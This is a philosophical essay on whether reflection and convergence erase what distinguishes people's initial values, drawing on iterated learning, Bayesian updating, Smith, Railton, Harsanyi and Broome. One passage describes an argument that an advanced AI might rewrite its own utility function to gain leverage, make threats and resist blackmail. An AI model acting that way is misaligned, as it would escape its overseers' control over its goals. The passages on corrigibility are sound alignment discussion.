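Mira and Tomas could also come to agree by listening to each other. In a simple model, usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person repeatedly replaces their figure with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose Mira starts at 0 and gives Tomas's figure a weight of 0.3, while Tomas starts at 10 and gives hers a weight of 0.1. After one round they are at 3 and 9, after two rounds they are at 4.8 and 8.4, and eventually they converge on 7.5.

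This figure is a quarter of the way from Tomas's starting point to Mira's, because she gives way three times as readily as he does. If Mira had started at 4, they would have agreed on 8.5. So they end up with the same view, but that view depends on where each of them started.

Counting bits confirms this. Suppose each of them starts at 0 or 10, independently and with equal probability, so that the pair of starting views contains 2 bits. If they have equal influence on each other, they end at 0, 5 or 10, and the consensus contains 1.5 of the 2 bits. The observer is unsure only when they end at 5, because she can't tell who started at 0 and who started at 10. With the unequal weights above, they end at 0, 2.5, 7.5 or 10, and she can work out both starting views exactly from the consensus.

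Premise 2 is therefore false if "similar outputs" means only that people end up agreeing, but true if it means that a person would have reached the same view even if she had started with a different one. To find out which is the case, one has to change an input and see whether the output changes, because agreement alone doesn't show this.

In a large group, however, averaging gives Mira little influence. If a million people count equally, moving her from 0 to 10 would move the consensus by 0.00001, which is a difference in principle but too small for anyone to notice. Averaging is also more like extrapolating what people would want if they had "grown up farther together" than like one person's reflective equilibrium.

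### Several places to end

Many processes have more than one fixed point. Suppose people with figures below 5 move halfway to 0 at each step, and everyone else moves halfway to 10. There are then two basins of attraction, and in the limit the output shows only which one a person started in. If people are equally likely to start in either, the output retains 1 bit of information about where they started.

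This bit may be a poor summary of where someone started. Two people who start at 0.1 and 4.9 end up in the same place despite their large initial disagreement, while two who start at 4.9 and 5.1 end up 10 points apart despite having nearly agreed.

Freivogel's simulations have much the same structure, with more endpoints. If the 1,143 starting views that merged into 22 equilibria are equally likely, the input contains about 10.2 bits of information, and the output can preserve at most 4.5 of them. It preserves fewer if some equilibria attract more starting views than others, and random choices between tied options reduce the number further. More than half of the information is therefore lost, even though people still disagree. The objector could give up premise 1 and still complain that reflection loses much of what people start with.

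### Learners who end up with their own bias

The process that pulled everyone to 6 was stipulated to do so. Research on how languages change provides a less artificial example, and we can prove where its endpoint comes from. In *iterated learning*, a model that Simon Kirby introduced, the first learner sees some data, such as a few sentences, and forms a hypothesis about the language they come from. She then produces sentences of her own, from which a second learner forms a hypothesis, and so on down the chain.

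Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, asked what happens if the learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner has a *prior*, which assigns a probability *p*(*h*) to every hypothesis *h* before she sees any data. After seeing data *d*, she assigns *h* the *posterior* probability

*p*(*h*|*d*) = *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*)

where *p*(*d*|*h*) is the probability that a speaker of language *h* would produce *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the average of this over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior, so that she adopts a language with a posterior probability of 70% in 70% of cases. Statisticians call this sampling from the posterior.

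Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a given language far down the chain approaches its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. The proof has two steps. Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability that a learner speaks *h* is exactly *p*(*h*). The probability that she produces data *d* is then *p*(*d*), just as the next learner expects. Averaged over all the data she might receive, the next learner adopts *h* with probability

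Σ *p*(*h*|*d*) *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*)

where both sums run over *d*, and the last step holds because the probabilities of all the data that a speaker of *h* might produce add up to 1. So once the chain has reached the prior, it stays there.

The second step uses a standard theorem about random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the process doesn't run in a fixed cycle, then the probabilities of the hypotheses approach the same stable values from any starting point. Intuitively, the influence of the first learner's data fades because they are used only once, while the prior is applied again at every step.

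Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the result with two one-word languages. The languages agree on whether to say the word for half of all objects and disagree on the rest. Each learner sees how the previous one responds to one object. In one version, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and every learner gives language 1 a prior probability of 60%.

Suppose a learner hears a speaker of language 2. Half the time, the languages agree on the object, so she learns nothing about which one the speaker uses and adopts language 1 with probability 0.6. If the response fits only language 2, that probability falls to about 0.07. If the speaker makes a mistake and the response fits only language 1, it rises to about 0.97. Overall, she adopts language 1 with probability 0.36, compared with 0.76 if she had heard a speaker of language 1. Four learners later, the two probabilities are 0.594 and 0.604, and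 both are converging to 0.6.

In bits, the loss is rapid. If the first speaker is equally likely to speak either language, the next learner's language contains about 0.12 bits about the first speaker's, and four learners later less than a thousandth of a bit remains. (The process involves chance, so one has to use the general definition of mutual information here and not the shortcut for deterministic processes.)

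At any late stage, about 60% of the chains have language 1 and 40% have language 2, and each chain keeps switching between the two. But you can infer practically nothing about how a chain began from the language it has at that stage. Disagreement between people's final views therefore doesn't prove that a process has preserved anything about their starting views, because chance may have decided which of several views each person ended with.

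### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, consider the same hypotheses, know how likely each language is to produce any given data, and learn from only one predecessor. Griffiths and Kalish show that a large population in which everyone learns from a randomly chosen member behaves the same way, except that the prior determines what share of the population speaks each language. In later models where each learner hears several people, the prior is less directly linked to the outcome.

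The chain reproduces the prior only if the learners also sample from the posterior. If each learner instead adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, the prior still has a strong influence, but the chain no longer reproduces it. In the two-language example, language 1 would turn up about 95% of the time in the long run, although its prior probability is only 60%. The result would be the same for any prior between 50% and 95%, because it depends only on how often speakers make mistakes and how far the languages overlap. A weak preference shared by all the learners can therefore dominate a chain, while information about the first speaker's language is still lost.

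Finally, forgetting requires data that are noisy or leave the learner in doubt, so that the chain can leave any language it reaches. If the two languages disagreed about every object and speakers never made mistakes, every learner would acquire her predecessor's language perfectly, and everyone in the chain would speak the first speaker's language. The example would then have two basins of attraction and would preserve the full bit.

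The influence of the starting point lasts longer in more complicated languages. According to a formal analysis listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, learners of *n* yes-or-no features lose that influence within a number of generations that grows no faster than *n* log *n*.

### An experiment with chains of students

Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the prediction on 288 psychology students at the University of Louisiana. The students saw horizontal bars of different widths and predicted the height of the vertical bar that went with each. During training, they made 50 predictions and saw the correct height after each one. They then made 50 more without feedback, half for widths they had seen and half for new ones. The researchers used these answers as the "correct" heights for the next student in the chain, without telling anyone.

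The experiment had 32 chains of nine students each. The first student in each chain learned pairs of widths and heights. The pairs formed an increasing straight line in eight chains, a decreasing straight line in eight, and a U-shaped curve in eight, and were random in the remaining eight. Earlier experiments had shown that people find increasing straight lines the easiest to learn and tend to guess them first, so the researchers expected chains to end with an increasing line.

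Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising line, usually after only a few students. This happened even with random starting pairs. Three chains ended with a decreasing line, and one did not settle.

The starting point may still have had some influence on where the chains ended. Two of the eight chains that began with a decreasing line also ended with one, compared with one of the other 24. These numbers are too small to prove much, and a shared bias that mostly favours increasing lines but gives decreasing ones some chance would also produce a few chains that end with a decreasing line. Kalish and colleagues acknowledged that they would need far more data to confirm that the chains had reached their stable state. Still, most of the final students held beliefs about the bars that had very little to do with what the first students had seen.

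In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, other researchers report a similar finding for colour words. They ran 30 chains of 13 learners each. To see when the influence of the starting point disappeared, they began the chains with very different ways of dividing up the colours, some by hue, some by lightness and some at random. The vocabularies moved towards patterns that are common across the world's languages.

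### Is a reflecting person like a chain of learners?

A chain of learners can run inside one mind as well as across many people. In *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish use a participant's answers to generate what either she or someone else sees next. Something like this may happen when a person reflects over many years. She doesn't remember all her earlier judgments, so she reconstructs her position from the few she remembers and fills the gaps with what seems plausible to her. If she does this often enough, her final view may reflect her sense of what is plausible much more than the judgments she began with. A slight bias in each reconstruction could have a large effect in the end.

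But a learner in a chain never sees the data that her predecessors started from, while a person who reflects can usually go back to her original judgments. Suppose that in the two-language example, the first response fits only language 2, and every later learner sees this response as well as what her predecessor produced. The first response then acts as part of every later learner's prior. By the same proof, the chain approaches the probability of language 1 given that response, about 7%, instead of the original prior of 60%. The starting point keeps its influence as long as people keep consulting it. A faithfulness requirement in reflective equilibrium has a similar purpose.

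The learners also receive no new evidence from outside the chain. If Mira and Tomas both check the hospital's records and come to agree about its policy, they agree because of the records, and we shouldn't infer that they merely shared a bias. The learners never question their prior either, whereas wide reflective equilibrium allows a person to revise her standards of plausibility along with everything else. The proof doesn't cover someone who does that, and she might end up far from her initial bias.

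Even where the comparison holds, it is less damaging to reflection than it first appears, because each learner has their own prior. If Mira is every learner in the chain, her reflection returns her prior, and Tomas's returns his. They end up with similar views only if their priors were similar. The evidence on whether people share priors is mixed. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* mentions a study in which chains within one person and chains across people revealed largely the same biases, but the paper's own participants made errors that were more alike within a person than between people. If people's priors differ, repeated reflection could completely erase Mira's first judgments and still lead her to a view that Tomas would never have reached.

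## What could explain convergence, if it happens?

If thirty pupils write down the same answer to a sum, they may all have calculated correctly, or the teacher may have made them redo it until they wrote the number she wanted. The answers alone don't show which happened. Interpersonal convergence raises the same problem. If Mira and Tomas would reach the same view, and would have reached it from many other starting points too, that view would contain little information about either of them. Whether they should mind depends on why they converged.

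### Evidence that outweighs the starting point

Mira gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a new clinic has shortened waiting times, and Tomas gives it 0.8. They then see ten independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

By Bayes' rule, each observation doubles each person's odds on the claim. Mira starts with odds of 1 to 4. Ten observations multiply them by 1,024, so she ends with odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of about 0.996. Tomas starts at 4 to 1 and ends at 4,096 to 1, or about 0.9998.

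For practical purposes the priors are lost, although, as with the process that moved everyone halfway to 6, the starting points could still be worked out from the exact figures. Neither Mira nor Tomas has a reason to mind, because they relied on their first estimates only when they had nothing better. The procedure didn't determine the answer either, because if the observations had pointed just as strongly the other way, both would have ended below 0.01.

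This works only if neither of them starts out completely certain and they agree about what the observations show. If Tomas thought each observation was half as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, he would fall from 0.8 to 0.004 while Mira rose to 0.996, leaving them further apart than they began. Moral disagreements are often like this. One person treats a strong feeling of disgust as evidence that an act is wrong, while another treats it as evidence about the first person's upbringing.

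People may converge even without making the same observations. According to Edge's *The Convergence of Belief Change*, the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that rational agents with different private information come to agree as their beliefs become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. But his theorem assumes that the agents have the same prior, so it explains how people can pool what they have learned, but not how they could come to agree if their convictions differed from the start.

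### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith extended this kind of explanation from beliefs to desires in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Hubin (1999) explains in *Converging on values* that Smith distinguished the reasons that motivate a person, which depend on her actual desires, from normative reasons, which depend on what she would desire if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones. She also deliberates correctly, which includes imagining her options vividly and making her desires cohere.

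Smith claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires. His evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, even on questions that once seemed as deadlocked as today's disputes. He thought the best explanation was that people were using reason alone to discover moral truths that are far from obvious. If so, people would lose their initial desires much as Mira and Tomas lost their priors.

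Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, disputed both the claim and the evidence for it. Smith had allowed for tastes by counting them among a person's circumstances, so that a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit the wine bar. Sobel replied that people also have ideals, which differ from tastes, and borrowed an example from Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, but he opposes being cruel even if he came to want to be. Some ideals are personal. For example, someone may want toKeep dressing fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, without thinking that everyone else must share this ideal. Full convergence would require people to agree about personal ideals too, and Sobel saw no reason to expect this.

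Sobel pointed out that people have often reached moral agreement through bad arguments, or because those who disagreed were in no position to object. Others agreed because they shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Smith also shared Derek Parfit's hope that ethics might progress faster now that fewer people base it on religion. But if past agreement depended so heavily on religious authority, it is poor evidence of what well-informed people would agree on without that authority.

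Smith later gave up his original argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could reasonably accept. We would already have to know which moral beliefs are right to say which of them reasoned badly, and convergence was supposed to establish that. Smith credits the problem to Kelly and McGrath and calls his earlier attempt "a failure".

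Smith now defends a more limited convergence on different grounds. An agent is a being that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants, and some agents are better at this than others. The best would reliably do what they have most reason to do. But a person's present desires may lead her to ruin her own future chances, and other people may interfere with her. Smith argues that ideal agents would therefore all want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and would all want not to interfere with anyone. They could otherwise want very different things, which he no longer sees as a problem.

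A critic could object that these agents agree only because Smith wrote two desires into his description of an ideal agent. Smith replies that the desires follow from what it takes to be good at acting at all. I doubt this is true of each individual, since a person can benefit from neighbours who leave her alone even if she doesn't want to leave them alone.

People might also agree about what is good without being motivated by it. *Convergence and Compromise* therefore asks whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would both come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it.

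### Williams on what would explain moral agreement

Bernard Williams took a more radical position than Sobel in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He argued that even if everyone came to agree about ethics, it would be wrong to think that the way things are had guided them to that agreement. Hilary Putnam quotes and criticises the argument in his lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*.

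When scientists agree, the best explanation may be that their answer represents how things are. Williams thought that investigators very unlike us could reach the same physics, because physics depends as little as possible on anyone's point of view. He called the picture they would share the "absolute conception" of the world. Investigators with different eyes might have no use for the concept of green, even though it is true that grass is green. Ethical concepts such as chastity are narrower still, because they depend on the interests of a particular community. Williams accepted that people in that community can know whether someone is chaste, but he denied that all inquirers would have to arrive at the concept.

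Putnam doubts that the absolute conception makes sense. He argues that physics might predict the marks and noises people make, but it can't explain how these describe anything, so it can't explain how people come to have a conception of the world at all. He also argues that green may be an objective property of surfaces that reflect relatively little red light. If he is right, the absence of values from physics is no special reason to doubt them. But someone who thinks moral facts would lead people to agree still has to explain how those facts influence what people believe.

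If Williams is right, evidence can explain why Mira and Tomas correct their factual errors but not why they come to share values. This doesn't yet help the objector, because something about Mira and Tomas themselves might explain why they come to share values.

### People may start out more alike than they seem

People argue about what divides them, which can make them look more different than they are. Suppose everyone gives the same answers to 95 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and Mira and Tomas disagree about the other five. If each settles these five by working out what the 95 shared answers imply, the process removes at most 5 bits of information, and the final view comes from judgments both already held.

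Sobel grants that argument can lead people "who actually agree about morality to see that they agree". He counts this against Smith, who needed agreement among all possible rational agents, however different they were at first. But it helps answer the complaint about lost information, because a process that uncovers existing agreement has not imposed it.

One writer suggests that shared evolutionary origins might give people this common material. The writer defends moral convergence without assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Despite suggesting a shared origin, the writer roughly guessed that there was only a 15% chance that humans would converge because of something peculiar to humanity, compared with 40% that individual humans would end up with significantly different values and 45% that some alien minds would converge with us as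 well. A reader objected that the overlap among people could come from conformity, in which case societies that had never met might not share it.

Common starting material can also be biased, in which case reflection may lead everyone to the same mistake, much as the chains of learners drifted towards a bias they shared. In the example, Mira gives up those of her five answers that set her apart, which are exactly the particulars the objector wants to protect. But she gives them up because her own other judgments outweigh them. She would have grounds for complaint if the process gave the 95 answers extra weight because other people also held them, but reflective equilibrium doesn't require that.

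### Pressures that everyone faces

People might also converge because they face the same practical problems. The defender of convergence without realism imagines one society that deeply values paperclips and another that deeply values staples. Both would probably forbid stealing, because a society where people steal from each other produces less of either. They would agree on that rule but still want different things. A critic of this argument added that a bargain between them over how many of each to make would be a compromise and not convergence.

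Pressure can also change what an agent ultimately wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might have reason to modify its own utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome, if other agents can partly observe it. The change could help the AI cooperate, make credible promises, threaten others and resist blackmail. For instance, an AI that could make 100 paperclips alone might make 150 with help from others who trust only agents that value honesty for its own sake. Its goal of making paperclips would then give it a reason to start valuing honesty that way. Miller and colleagues suggest that in highly competitive environments, such agents might end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents.

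This explanation is the least comforting so far. If Mira gives up her loyalty to her mother because nobody will trade with people who have such loyalties, she has learned only that the loyalty keeps her from trading, not that it was a mistake. A reward for changing her mind is not an argument that she was wrong, so it has no place in reflective equilibrium. If a refinement process included such rewards, the objector could fairly say that the process was supplying the answer.

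### Correcting distorted values

Different people might also converge because reflection removes different distortions from similar underlying values. Wei Dai raised this possibility in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* as a question about AI safety. Paul Christiano had argued that an AI doesn't need to know its overseer's preferences exactly if it is *corrigible*, or willing to let the overseer correct it. In his argument, even an AI with only a rough idea of those preferences can tell that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so AIs that start with different small errors converge.

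Dai pointed out that the overseer may be wrong about her own values too. She may give too much weight to a current ideology, or be too ready to try dangerous new experiences. She may also have bad *meta-level* preferences, which affect how her other preferences change. For example, she might have no interest in arguments against her moral beliefs, or admire people for being certain. An AI that faithfully helps her could then help her go further wrong. For the two of them to reach her true values, those values would need a broad basin of attraction of their own, and Dai asked how anyone could tell whether they have one.

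A small model illustrates what is at stake. A person has many moral beliefs, some sound and some mistaken. In each round, she re-examines every belief by consulting three of her present beliefs at random and following the majority. Sound beliefs steer her right, and mistaken ones steer her wrong. If a share *p* of her beliefs is sound, the share after one round is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Someone who starts with 60% sound beliefs has about 65% after one round, 80% after three and 99.8% after six. Someone who starts with 40% has about 35% after one round, 20% after three and 0.2% after six. Both use the same method, and in the end neither finds anything to change.

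One reply to Dai suggested that the real basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. A person can recover from many wrong answers to specific questions if she has good general standards for spotting mistakes, because they let her remove errors faster than she adds them. The writer thought people were less likely to be badly wrong about such standards than about specific values. But Dai's examples of bad meta-level preferences are failures of these same standards, and he doubted that humanity would take enough care.

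Another reply asked whether the basin contains only one stable point. People and a corrigible AI would influence each other for generations, and each step could seem reasonable to the people alive at the time. Even so, the steps might lead to any of several outcomes, including some that we would now rightly reject.

It is also unclear what "true values" means here. Another participant in the debate knew of no way to identify a person's true values except as those she would reach, fairly reliably, by reflecting in the way she most endorsed. On that definition, a person without a broad basin of attraction has no well-defined true values. But if her true values are by definition the ones her reflection leads to, we can't discover that reflection leads her to them, and we can't explain convergence by saying that reflection corrected her errors. That explanation needs an independent standard of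 error. Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing is one, because he held it before he began to reflect.

### Armstrong's argument about stopping

In the model above, both people reach a stable view, though one is right about almost everything and the other is wrong about almost everything. Stuart Armstrong made the general point in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), which lists reflective equilibrium among procedures that can go wrong in this way.

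In Armstrong's account, a person stops reflecting when her morality is fully consistent and she no longer has any urge to change her moral views or the rules by which she revises them. She therefore uses only her final morality to judge whether it is final. She hopes that her initial values will lead somewhere good, but this stopping rule doesn't refer to them. Likewise, the equation for a fixed point, *f*(*y*) = *y*, doesn't include the starting view. If the process ends badly, she will have a coherent view and no wish to reconsider it, just as she would if it had ended well. The same is true of coherent extrapolated volition.

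He then considers errors, which any real process will contain. An error that leaves a person's view unstable gives her a reason to go on thinking, and she may correct it. If an error leaves her with a stable view, she stops. So errors tend to make reflection end too early. In his example, someone wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, and the problem becomes much easier if she drops one of them at any point. Once she has, her remaining views are unlikely to bring it back.

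Even a very small yearly risk of losing a value makes the loss almost certain if it is permanent and reflection goes on for long enough. Suppose she has a 1% chance each year of dropping one of the values and never recovering it. The chance that she still has both is about 37% after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. If she also had a 1% chance each year of recovering a value she had dropped, she would have both about half the time in the long run.

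Armstrong adds that a person might lose values through temptation as well as confusion. While exploring a possible future, she could become so attracted to it that she overwrites her objections.

Williams described a similar loss in whole societies. People who reflect on a concept like chastity may stop using it, and then they can no longer form the beliefs that depended on it. He thought there was "no route back from reflectiveness", but also that people could gain understanding in the process and that trying to suppress reflection would be disastrous. A permanent change isn't necessarily bad. Mira, for example, won't return to her false belief about the hospital. Armstrong's worry applies when someone drops a value because this makes her problem easier, without having found any reason against it.

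His argument doesn't by itself explain why different people would agree. He thinks there are many stable states, and that early errors can lead to very different ones. If Mira happens to drop culture and Tomas drops freedom, they end up disagreeing. The process can bring them together only if it pushes both in the same direction, for example by favouring whichever value is easier to state as a simple rule. The preference for simple theories had this kind of effect in Freivogel's simulations. The sentences in those simulations had no content, so the starting views must have merged because of the arguments connecting the sentences and the rules for revising views, not because of moral truth or human nature.

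### How to avoid stopping in the wrong place

Armstrong's post lists four kinds of remedy. One is to reduce errors in the extrapolation. This would make it less likely that someone loses a value by accident, but even a process without errors could stop at a bad point. Another is to work out all or most of the correct values in advance, which would leave little for the process to do.

A third option is to stay close to the starting point. This brings the person's initial values back into the definition of success, as the faithfulness term does in the model by Beisbart and colleagues, but it also limits how far someone with terrible values can improve. The fourth is to work out what bad endpoints have in common and avoid them. Someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as bad, and that judgment wouldn't come from the person's own reflection.

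A commenter proposed a further rule that a person may not resolve an inconsistency in a way that makes her morality less complex. Morality would then develop like a body of law rather than shrink to something like the Ten Commandments. Armstrong recalled once making a similar suggestion, that final values be required to be about as complex as human values. The commenter's rule would block the shortcut in Armstrong's example, because a morality that protects both culture and freedom is more complex than one that protects only one.

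Another commenter doubted that "more consistent" can be separated from "less complex". Someone who applies one set of moral rules to people of one race and another to everyone else could become more consistent by applying the same rules to everyone. Her morality would also become simpler, so the proposed rule would count against the change. The proposed rule would also not count against a person replacing her concern for human cultures with an equally complicated concern for something she had never cared about, because the total complexity would stay the same.

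Others questioned whether dropping a value makes a morality more consistent. One argued that a morality without the value is inconsistent with the original. On this view, a person should instead redefine her old values in better terms and check that the new ones still fit the situations where the old ones worked, so that she can notice and repair any loss. Someone replied that the hard part is defining which changes are legitimate. Some participants preferred to give up the idea of a final state and ask what kind of continuing change people would want.

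### Which explanation the objection needs

When people converge, it doesn't follow that the procedure has replaced their values with its own answer, as the objector claims. Evidence may have brought Mira and Tomas together, in which case different evidence would have led them elsewhere. They may have worked out what their common judgments implied, or Mira may have given up a prejudice by standards she already accepted. People may also agree not to steal because it helps some of them make more paperclips and others make more staples, and they still have their different values.

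The objection succeeds only if the process itself produced the agreement, so that people would have reached the same view even if the evidence, their shared judgments and their own standards of error had all been different. This includes pressure that changes what people want, if someone has made it part of the process. Several of these explanations can apply to one person's reflection. Mira might correct her error about the hospital because she checked the records, but stop counting her promise to her mother because a theory without it was tidier. The objection would then apply only to the promise.

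Convergence is also a poor sign of the damage that Armstrong describes, because people who dropped difficult values at random would lose just as much and still end up with different views.

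## Can people share principles and still each get what they in particular want?

Mira and Tomas could end up with the same principles and still live as differently as before. Suppose they both come to accept "let each live by her own tastes". Mira then gets quiet and Tomas gets music. The principle mentions neither quiet nor music, because it treats their tastes as facts to which it applies. The difference between them therefore survives in how they live, even though it doesn't appear in their final principles.

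### Agreement on rules and agreement on outcomes

This reply to the objection depends on distinguishing two kinds of convergence. People converge on a *rule* when they come to accept the same principle, and on an *outcome* when the principles they accept assign the same thing to all of them. If Mira and Tomas both accepted "everyone should live in quiet", they would converge on both. If they both accept "let each live by her own tastes", they converge only on the rule. People can also agree on an outcome without sharing a rule, as when a utilitarian and a contractualist both refuse to frame an innocent man.

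The rule works like a function *g* that takes a person's taste *t* and returns what she should have, *g*(*t*). Everyone ends up with the same *g*, so an observer can't learn whether Mira prefers quiet or music from the rule she accepts. But the observer can learn it from what the rule assigns to her, and if half of all people prefer each, that is one full bit of information. Premise 2, that convergence discards what distinguished people, is then true only of their principles, because their lives still reflect their different tastes.

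However, the rule can only preserve tastes that people still have when they apply it. If reflection had already replaced Mira's love of quiet with a love of music, she would get music. The rule is also incomplete, because if Mira and Tomas live on either side of a thin wall, they need a further rule about hours or volume. Thicker walls would also work, since neither of them cares what the other hears.

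### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton's account of what is good for a person depends on that person's actual condition. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Railton calls the resulting person A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition.

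Railton asks what A+ would want for A, because the idealisation would distort what A+ wants for himself. A+ already has all the information, so he has no use for more, but he might well want the ignorant A to find some.

In Railton's example, Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. He also considers how unpleasant Lonnie would find them and whether Lonnie could learn to like them. Lonnie's tastes therefore influence the advice, even though it goes against his craving.

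Suppose that Mira-Plus and Tomas-Plus know the same facts. Railton observes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, so the two advisers might want much the same things for themselves. Their advice could still differ, because Mira-Plus is advising someone who can't bear noise and Tomas-Plus is advising someone who would be miserable without music. Railton expects people's interests to be only as similar as the people and their circumstances, and he thinks no single kind of life is likely to suit everyone. His account doesn't depend on the agreement among rational desires that Smith once hoped for.

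It does need the advice to be reasonably definite. Railton suggests that we can predict how a person's desires would change if she learned one new fact, and could work up to complete knowledge by adding facts one at a time. He admits that this assumes the order makes no difference in the end. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order affects even philosophers' moral judgments, which is some reason to doubt that assumption, although the people they tested were far from having complete knowledge.

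The account also covers only what is good *for* a person. Railton accepts that some people may be so constituted that they need something repulsive in order to flourish. He would call their desires morally bad, but he wouldn't deny that satisfying them is good for those people. So an adviser who faithfully serves a cruel person may recommend cruelty, and we need moral principles from elsewhere to rule it out. (Some critics also complain that so idealised a self would be a stranger to the person she advises.)

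### Could everyone rank all lives in the same way?

Railton's advisers each judge one person's life, but to decide whether Tomas's music matters more than Mira's quiet, someone has to compare the two. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, proposes comparing *extended alternatives*, which combine a person's objective circumstances with her attitudes, such as "living in a noisy street with Mira's tastes" or "living in a noisy street with Tomas's tastes". An extended preference is a preference between two such alternatives.

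Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that it isn't odd to have preferences about being somebody else, because people often prefer things they know they cannot have. For example, someone with an incurable illness can still prefer to be well.

If everyone had the same extended preferences, everyone would accept a single ranking of lives that took account of every difference in taste. Mira and Tomas would agree that quiet is better for someone with her tastes and music for someone with his. They would even agree about which of them was better off. Everything particular to either of them would be part of the lives being ranked, and none of it would affect how they ranked those lives.

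Harsanyi argued in 1977 that people do have the same extended preferences. Suppose one person would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a life of contemplation and a taste for contemplation. Something must have caused this difference, such as their genes or upbringing. Harsanyi concluded that the descriptions of the alternatives are incomplete and should include these causes. The choice would then be between a life of adventure, with a taste for adventure and the history that produces that taste, and the corresponding life of contemplation. Once the descriptions include everything that could make the two people differ, he thought, they must rank the alternatives the same way.

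Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, showed where this goes wrong. Suppose a person cares about comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, and comfort matters more to her as she gets older. If her age is *t*, her preferences might fit the function

*U*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*

Suppose she has 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. Using natural logarithms, *U* is about 3.77 when she is 20 and 3.85 when she is 40. It is tempting to conclude that she would rather be 40. But we could just as well divide the function by *t*/100:

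*V*(*c*, *e*; *t*) = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) log *e*

At any given age, *V* ranks combinations of comfort and excitement exactly as *U* does, so it represents the same preferences. Yet *V* falls from about 18.85 at age 20 to 9.63 at age 40. We can't infer from either function whether she wants to be older, because her age determines how she ranks comfort and excitement but isn't one of the things she ranks.

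Harsanyi makes the same mistake on a larger scale. There may be a single psychological law that predicts everyone's extended preferences from their causes, but it would give a different ranking for each set of causes. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects that a financial adviser would prefer the reverse. Adding the history behind each set of values to the descriptions of these lives doesn't make the rankings agree, because Broome's own history still determines how he ranks the longer descriptions. In the same way, a refinement process can be universal and still give different people different results.

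Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's work. If Tomas took on all of Mira's characteristics, nothing of Tomas would remain, so how good her life would be for him is just how good it is for her. The same goes for anyone else who imagines being Mira. Broome accepts this, but he denies that everyone must therefore have the same preference between Mira's life and Tomas's. Well-informed, rational people can give different weights to knowledge and luxury, and he doubts that there is always a fact about whose weights are right.

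Harsanyi thought people share basic desires, such as those for health, friendship and knowledge, but prioritize them differently even when fully informed, so he didn't expect them to want the same lives. He imagines a gifted young man, Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. Others might be right to tell Peter that he has misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job, but they have no grounds to tell him that mathematics is intrinsically worthier if he has no desire to choose by that standard.

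Harsanyi says that when we compare the lives of two other people, we should set our own attitudes aside as far as we can, as a historian with strong political views tries to be fair to the past. He admits that nobody can do this completely, but thinks that different people's comparisons will usually be fairly close. This is a sensible way to judge between Mira and Tomas. But if Mira refined her own values this way, the objector would be right, because she would reach agreement by leaving her own attitudes out.

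### Respecting a taste without sharing it

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people's extended preferences can differ. In their version of his example, Olga values an academic life and Neil values a banker's high earnings. They then ask whether everyone must at least accept each person's ranking of her *own* possible lives. For example, if Petra prefers meat to fish, must Quinn agree that eating meat would be better for someone with Petra's tastes?

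They find no good reason why he must. Quinn can fully respect Petra's right to order meat while preferring that he eat fish if he were Petra and had her tastes. Olga may have a stronger preference of this kind. She might think so little of a banker's values that she would rather live as an academic even if she came to hold them, leaving them unsatisfied.

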